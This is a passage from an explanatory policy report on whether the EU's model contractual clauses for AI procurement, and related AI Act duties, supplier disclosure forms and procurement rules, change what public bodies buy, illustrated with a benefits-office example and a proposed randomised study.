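The argument for leaving blanks is that buyers have different needs. The Public Buyers Community asks each buyer to judge whether the terms are sufficient and proportionate for its purchase, and to customise them. Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU* reports that the commentary suggests some safeguards, such as risk management and audit mechanisms, even for systems that pose no clear risk. Terms that apply so widely can't set a single accuracy figure, because an error rate that is tolerable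 for spotting rubbish bags would be unacceptable in a benefits office.

Sanchez-Graells wants a library of developed options for each annex, not universal numbers. An entry for benefits software might suppose that an office receives 20,000 claims a year, of which 5% contain an error, and can check 1,000. Overall accuracy would be a useless measure, because software that flagged nothing would be right 95% of the time. Checking at random would find about 50 errors, so Annex G could require that at least 300 of the 1,000 claims ranked highest contain an error. It could also require that, among claims with no error, the share sent for checking differ by no more than one percentage point between single parents and couples. It would have to specify who measures this, how often, and on which claims. Another city could change the numbers and keep the structure, which is the kind of adaptation intended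 in the commentary.

### A standard for the buyer's own process

A full set of annexes won't help a city that has misunderstood its problem. IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a process for public bodies buying AI. The steps are defining the problem, preparing the solicitation, evaluating the vendor and the proposed solution, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards.

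A process standard such as IEEE 3119 governs what the buyer does, so the benefits office could follow it perfectly and still buy nothing. A contract clause creates a duty that one party can enforce against the other once they sign. A product standard covers the system itself, for instance how to measure its error rate or how well it must withstand tampering. Under the AI Act, if a provider follows the EU's harmonised product standards, its system is presumed to comply. Following IEEE 3119 gives a city no such legal protection.

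The Expert Group's wording confusingly put requirements for the system into criteria for the bidder. The process standard would clear this up because it treats the vendor and the solution separately. The standard fits EU law less well at the negotiation stage. In the EU's ordinary open procedure, a city may ask a bidder to clarify its offer but may not negotiate it. Before publishing the tender, a city that wants to negotiate its accuracy terms must choose a procedure that allows negotiation.

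### What the AI Act will require, and when

The Act puts most duties on providers, but public bodies that use high-risk systems have their own. Marxen lists, among others, following the instructions for use, assigning human oversight, telling people that the system is involved in decisions about them, and cooperating with the authorities. Public authorities must also register their use in an EU database. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act, explains that they have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

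These duties make several of the optional clauses nearly essential. The benefits office can't do a serious rights assessment if the supplier won't describe the model, and it will struggle to monitor the software without live access to the logs. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The claimant will ask the city for that explanation, and the city will need the supplier's help to give it.

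The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, amended the Act because technical standards and national supervision were running late and compliance was more burdensome than expected. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

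If a system is already on the market or in use when the rules begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A city that starts using its ranking software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore have two years and eight months longer to comply than a city that waits until the new year, which gives cities a reason to buy before the standards exist.

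It also gives the model clauses a larger role. According to the commentary, as quoted by the Oregon State Bar, they are "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable". A city can use them to require risk management, logs and human oversight from the day of delivery, regardless of when the statutory requirements take effect.

The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation should help buyers by extending this to the bodies that use the systems, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The benefits office could then check whether its software singles out an ethnic group, instead of relying on the supplier's tests. Under the same regulation, organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, only to take measures that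 support it. This is unhelpful for procurement, because someone in the benefits office has to understand Annex G well enough to fill it in.

### Procurement law and European suppliers

The AI Act regulates AI systems and their use, but it doesn't require cities to score bids on trustworthiness or to put AI clauses in their contracts. Neither does the main procurement directive, which dates from 2014 and has no rules specific to AI.

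In July 2024 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to revise the EU's public procurement directive to allow a preference for European products in certain strategic sectors. The Commission's 2025 AI action plan announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, whose headline aim was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan also called for secure EU-based cloud services for the most critical uses. Neither announcement included a compulsory trustworthiness test for the AI that governments buy.

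Preferring European suppliers could serve some of the Expert Group's aims. A supplier under EU jurisdiction is easier to audit and sue, and a local cloud service may reduce a city's dependence on a foreign one. But a European company can train a model on biased data as easily as a foreign company can. If a buyer gives points for origin without setting minimum safeguards, a European bidder with weak bias tests could beat a foreign one with good tests.

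### Should the requirements be compulsory?

DataEthics.eu argued in 2020 that public purchases of AI should include data ethics requirements and due diligence. The buyer would examine the planned model, its likely effects, and the supplier's skills, methods and management. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights took a similar position in a 2025 report on AI procurement and deployment. The report relies on the UN Guiding Principles, under which a state keeps its human rights obligations when a company delivers a service on its behalf. On that view, a city has the same duty to claimants whether it writes the software or buys it, so it can't treat a check for discrimination as optional.

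Sanchez-Graells goes further, arguing that procurement has become a "regulatory gatekeeper" for public-sector AI and cannot perform that role effectively. He wants an independent authority to approve AI purchases and certify the standards behind them. A specialist body could build up knowledge that a city buying one AI system every few years would not. Suppliers would also find it harder to wear down than a procurement officer working to a deadline.

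The main objections to more binding rules are the burden of compliance and the timing. The 2026 regulation describes a burden "heavier than expected" from rules that were only partly in force, and says that literacy duties weighed particularly on smaller enterprises. A legal duty to meet unfinished standards mostly creates work for consultants. An approval authority might also become a bottleneck, making a benefits office wait a year for permission to buy a modest tool.

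The timing objection is much stronger against detailed technical rules than against a duty on buyers to decide what they want. The law could require any public body buying a high-risk system to state accuracy and fairness thresholds in the tender and to publish its test results. Bidders would know the thresholds before spending money on an offer, and the buyer could set them without waiting for a harmonised standard. Small cities would still need help choosing sensible numbers, so the rule would work much better alongside the library of annexes that Sanchez-Graells proposes.

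## Have the clauses changed what governments buy or what suppliers build?

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the EU model clauses, so there is no direct evidence that they have changed anything. If they do have an effect, public bodies could put them into tenders, suppliers could then disclose more about their systems, the systems could become more accurate or less biased, and suppliers could sell the improved versions to other customers. None of these steps guarantees the next. For example, a city can sign a contract containing the clauses, leave the accuracy annex blank and receive the same software it would have received without them.

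The best evidence is about disclosure, and it comes from the United States.

### Use of the clauses in tenders

The network behind the clauses released the 2023 version for public bodies to try out and promised a note on where to report their experience, according to the Public Buyers Community's *EU model contractual AI clauses to pilot in procurements of AI*. By May 2026 the network's resource page, *Procurement of AI*, offered webinar slides, a protocol from Barcelona's city council and an interview about Amsterdam's experience, but no pilot report or count of tenders. The OECD's *MCC-AI-Light* (2026), an entry on the light version in an international database of AI policies, has no figures on use either.

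Amsterdam has had its own terms for longer than anyone else, but there seem to be no published results from the city. Any results would be hard to attribute to the terms, which Prinsen and Naves list as one of the city's four instruments, alongside a governance framework, an audit framework and a public register of algorithms. If Amsterdam's systems turned out to be better than other cities', any of the four could be the reason.

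In the one optimistic report, *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, Wall writes that the clauses are "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private companies' AI contracts. Wall is a practising lawyer who wrote soon after the 2025 revision, so this is better read as an early impression than as a measure of how widely the clauses are used.

Counting tenders is possible but laborious. The Public Buyers Community's *Innovation Partnerships (IP)* (2023) counts innovation partnerships, a procedure that combines research and purchase. The team searched TED, the EU's tender database, for 2016 to 2022, removed entries that weren't real innovation partnerships, and found 173 contracts in 18 countries. This is about 25 a year, in a database that receives roughly 198,000 award notices annually. Innovation partnerships have their own label in TED, whereas the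 AI clauses are a schedule to a contract, so a researcher would probably have to obtain and read the contracts to find them.

The low count also suggests that buyers may not use voluntary tools. The Commission's expert group on innovation procurement, which is separate from the one on AI, concluded in *Overcoming Legal Barriers for the Uptake of Innovation Procurement in the EU* (2025) that special procedures had failed to raise spending because cautious buyers "simply keep choosing not to use" them. The same could easily happen to the AI clauses, although attaching a schedule is much less work than learning a new procedure.

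### What suppliers disclose when asked

The GovAI Coalition is a group of US state and local governments that formed in 2023 and now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, testing and management. Suppliers fill it in themselves, and more than 300 public bodies use it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group.

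Suppliers were fairly good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. But 22 forms got the lowest score on training data, meaning they gave little or no relevant information. One supplier wrote that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images", without saying of what. Another described its data as "collected with proprietary methods". Ten forms got the middle score, typically for naming the kind of data, such as old permit files from local governments, but not which governments had supplied it. Many suppliers answered questions about responsible AI by leaving fields blank, giving broken links or writing that their processes were still in progress.

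Test results were just as scarce. Kuehnert and colleagues count 21 forms with no performance results (elsewhere they say 22 got the lowest score). Eighteen of the 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Suppliers who did give numbers often failed to describe the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None used a public data set, so buyers could not compare products. The benefits office would learn very little from that 90%, since software that never flagged a claim could score higher.

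The coalition puts completed forms in a searchable public registry, and suppliers have to submit one to join. The form therefore serves as an advertisement for small firms, and one supplier said it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. When asked about performance, another reported that its product cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70 to 90%. Some officials were happy with this, including one who cared how the AI solved the problem but not how it worked.

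Even suppliers that wanted to be open had reasons to withhold information. Competitors can read the registry, and suppliers expected that US public records laws could expose anything they wrote to a city. Many suppliers also build on another company's general-purpose model and don't know what data was used to train it. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

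Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. One supplier, asked when its system works badly, replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". That answer tells the city nothing useful, but the city could then ask which use cases cause problems. Another supplier wrote that mandatory human review dealt with bias, so the city could ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. A privacy specialist at one city recalled a supplier that answered as best it could because it trusted the city not to use the form as a trap. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify quality based on the forms alone, and suggest adding independent audits, trials and tests.

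The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether suppliers would have disclosed even less without the FactSheet. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition during the study, which might have made them judge the FactSheet more leniently, though their scores were still unfavorable.

### Refusals, and purchases without a tender

A city that gets a poor answer from a supplier can ask again or decline to buy. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities about what happens when cities try either. Suppliers refused to provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or to say whether they would train their models on the city's data, often citing intellectual property.

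One IT director, whom the researchers call Rebecca, cancelled a purchase after being told that basic performance information was "proprietary". Rebecca could do so because city policy required an AI review before anyone bought a system and did not accept that answer. In other cities, the reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, so a better questionnaire would not have helped them much. Many of those purchases went ahead after suppliers had failed to meet the city's standards.

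Disclosure sometimes made a difference. A supplier of autonomous drones disclosed where its technology was inaccurate, and the city rewrote its policy to keep the drones out of those places. The drones did not change, but residents were presumably better off.

Many purchases never reach the stage at which a city could ask for such clauses. Employees can buy cheap software with a government purchasing card, sign up for free services or accept donations. One city's trial of generative AI cost $5. Employees can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, usually without adding terms of their own. Suppliers also add AI features to software that a city already uses, and some employees struggled to switch them off.

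Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches US cities by routes like these. The true share is uncertain because they relied on interviews rather than a count of purchases, and their sample leans towards large cities. But even a modest share would matter, because most reforms of AI procurement apply only to formal tenders. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools. Such a review works best where every purchase goes through one central system, which few of the cities had.

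### Would the same happen in Europe?

Small purchases escape the EU's tender rules too. Only about a quarter of public procurement by value is subject to those rules and published on TED, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation* of the procurement directives (2025). National rules cover the rest, and a caseworker who pastes a claim into a free chatbot may not trigger any of them. European firms that build on general-purpose models also know as little about the training data as American firms do. Piggybacking is probably rarer in the EU, since EU law generally lets a public body use a shared framework agreement only if the agreement identified that body from the start.

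Disclosure could work better under the EU clauses than it does with the FactSheet. A supplier that signs them must give its documentation to one customer and breaches the contract if it doesn't, so it has less reason to write it as an advertisement. The AI Act will also require technical documentation for high-risk systems. Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether making documentation compulsory increases transparency or discourages it. They suggest comparing the Act with a New York City law that specifies how to calculate bias in hiring software, since a supplier can't easily answer a request for a particular ratio with marketing language.

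The follow-up conversation may be harder to arrange in Europe. EU buyers hold preliminary consultations with suppliers in only 1.39% of cases, according to *How strategic public procurement can help resolve the innovation paradox* (2026), an article from FORWIT, Austria's advisory council on research and innovation. Once the tender opens, equal-treatment rules limit what a city can discuss with one bidder.

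### How the systems behave

No study seems to compare the tested behaviour of systems bought with AI clauses and systems bought without them. Public bodies often lack the raw measurements needed for such a comparison. One city in Johnson and colleagues' study had bought a gunshot detection system, but the supplier provided neither performance results nor advice on how to get them, so city staff invented their own measures. Employees elsewhere thought monitoring was the supplier's job. A privacy specialist described asking suppliers for their R-squared, a statistic for how closely predictions fit the data, but not knowing whether the answer was good. A European city would have the same trouble filling in the accuracy annex.

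Recent research has focused on what public buyers should ask for. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose five groups of requirements: transparency, human control, users' competence, traceability and predictable behaviour. They derived these from earlier literature, examined no real tenders, and left empirical validation to future work.

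Their paper still helps in deciding what to test. They point out that a poor interface or time pressure can make a control unusable. A city that only checked for an override button would miss this problem. They recommend trials with representative users before the buyer accepts a system. The benefits office could give its caseworkers 50 old claims, deliberately misrank ten of them, and see how many the caseworkers correct in the time they normally have.

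### Products for other customers

There is also no evidence that AI clauses have changed what suppliers sell to other customers. The US interviews suggest that suppliers often change what cities buy instead, because software companies add AI to products they sell to everyone. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but losing one account is unlikely to make Zoom redesign the feature.

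The closest European evidence concerns purchasing rules in general. The 2014 procurement directives encouraged public bodies to consider environmental, social and innovation goals when they buy. In the European Commission's consultation, about a third of firms said the rules had led them to do more to meet environmental standards or consider social aspects, while over 40% disagreed. Only 22% saw an effect on innovation. Around 130 firms answered these questions, and they chose to take part, so the figures are a weak guide to companies in general. The results are less encouraging than those of the German research on innovation contracts, but that research measured firms' sales, not their opinions of the law.

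### Spending on innovation

The Expert Group also wanted governments to fund innovation. The Commission's benchmark of innovation procurement covers the EU's 27 members, the UK, Norway and Switzerland. It sets the level needed at 20% of procurement spending, which the panel on innovation procurement divides into 17% for innovative products and 3% for research and development. The panel says companies need that share to find enough early customers. SwissCore's *Doubling efforts in innovation procurement* reports that the EU reached 10.6% in 2022, and all 30 countries together 11.5%. The benchmark includes innovation of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much of the money went on AI or whether that AI was trustworthy.

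Austria did much of what the Expert Group would have liked. FORWIT reports that Austria ranked third for its innovation procurement policies and scored 100% for digital policy, and that its AI strategy describes the public sector as a reference customer for new technology. Yet the country spends only 2 to 3% of its procurement budget on innovation. It has no spending target, and FORWIT blames the low share on cautious buyers and the lack of early dialogue with suppliers.

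The European Commission's evaluation of the directives found similarly low use of innovation criteria. In a survey covering 2019 to 2024, public buyers reported using innovation criteria in 7 to 8% of their contracts and social criteria in 25%. The share of contracts awarded on more than price fell from 70% in 2006–2010 to 63% in 2017–2024, though much of the fall came from changes in the mix of tenders. These figures cover all purchases, and they would not capture bias limits that a city wrote into the technical specification instead of awarding points for them.

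Governments buy little AI partly because of complex procurement, fragmented data and regulatory uncertainty, which a Commission study identified as obstacles in 2024, according to the Public Buyers Community's *Adopt AI Study*. StepUp StartUps' *Public Sector Services and AI* (2025) adds skills gaps, and finds that start-ups take part in innovation procurement less than they could. Removing these obstacles would help a city buy AI faster, but the effect on quality would depend on which obstacle was removed. More skilled staff could write a proper accuracy annex, while a shorter procedure might leave them less time to write it.

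### A study that could detect an effect

Cities that use the clauses are probably more careful in other ways, so comparing them with cities that don't would be misleading. A better study would recruit public bodies that already plan to buy similar software, such as a tool for ranking benefit claims, and assign them at random to three groups. The first would buy as usual, the second would use the clauses with the annexes as they stand, and the third would use the clauses with specific limits on error rates and bias. If only the third group got better systems, that would support Sanchez-Graells's complaint about the empty annexes.

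An independent laboratory would then run every system on the same set of old claims, which the suppliers had never seen. It would count the errors among the highest-ranked claims and compare how often each system wrongly flagged different kinds of family. The test claims would have to come from random checks, because targeted checks bias the records. The laboratory would repeat the test a year later. The researchers should also record prices and abandoned purchases, since the clauses might do the most good by stopping a city from buying a bad system.

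The study would have to be large. Suppose half of the systems bought in the usual way would pass the bias test, and the clauses raised that share to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 93 purchases in each of the three groups, or 279 in all. That is over 100 more than all the innovation partnerships awarded in seven years. Researchers would need even more purchases if a few suppliers sold to most of the cities, because results from copies of the same product are not independent.

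Shared suppliers can also hide the clauses' effect. If a firm improves its software for a city with the clauses and sells the same version to a city without them, both cities get better software and researchers find no difference between the groups, even though the Expert Group hoped improvements would spread this way. Researchers could reduce the problem by assigning the clauses to whole regions that use different suppliers, or by tracking which version each city receives.

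Researchers could also measure directly whether the clauses' effects spread to the versions that suppliers sell to insurers. Because tenders are scored, researchers could compare firms that narrowly won a contract with the clauses to firms that narrowly lost one. They would test each firm's insurer version before the tender and again a year or two later. If the winners' products improved more, the contract would be a likely reason.

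It would be best to start comparing cities that use the clauses with cities that don't before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. After that, suppliers of new systems will have many of the same obligations in both groups, and the difference between the groups will be harder to find.
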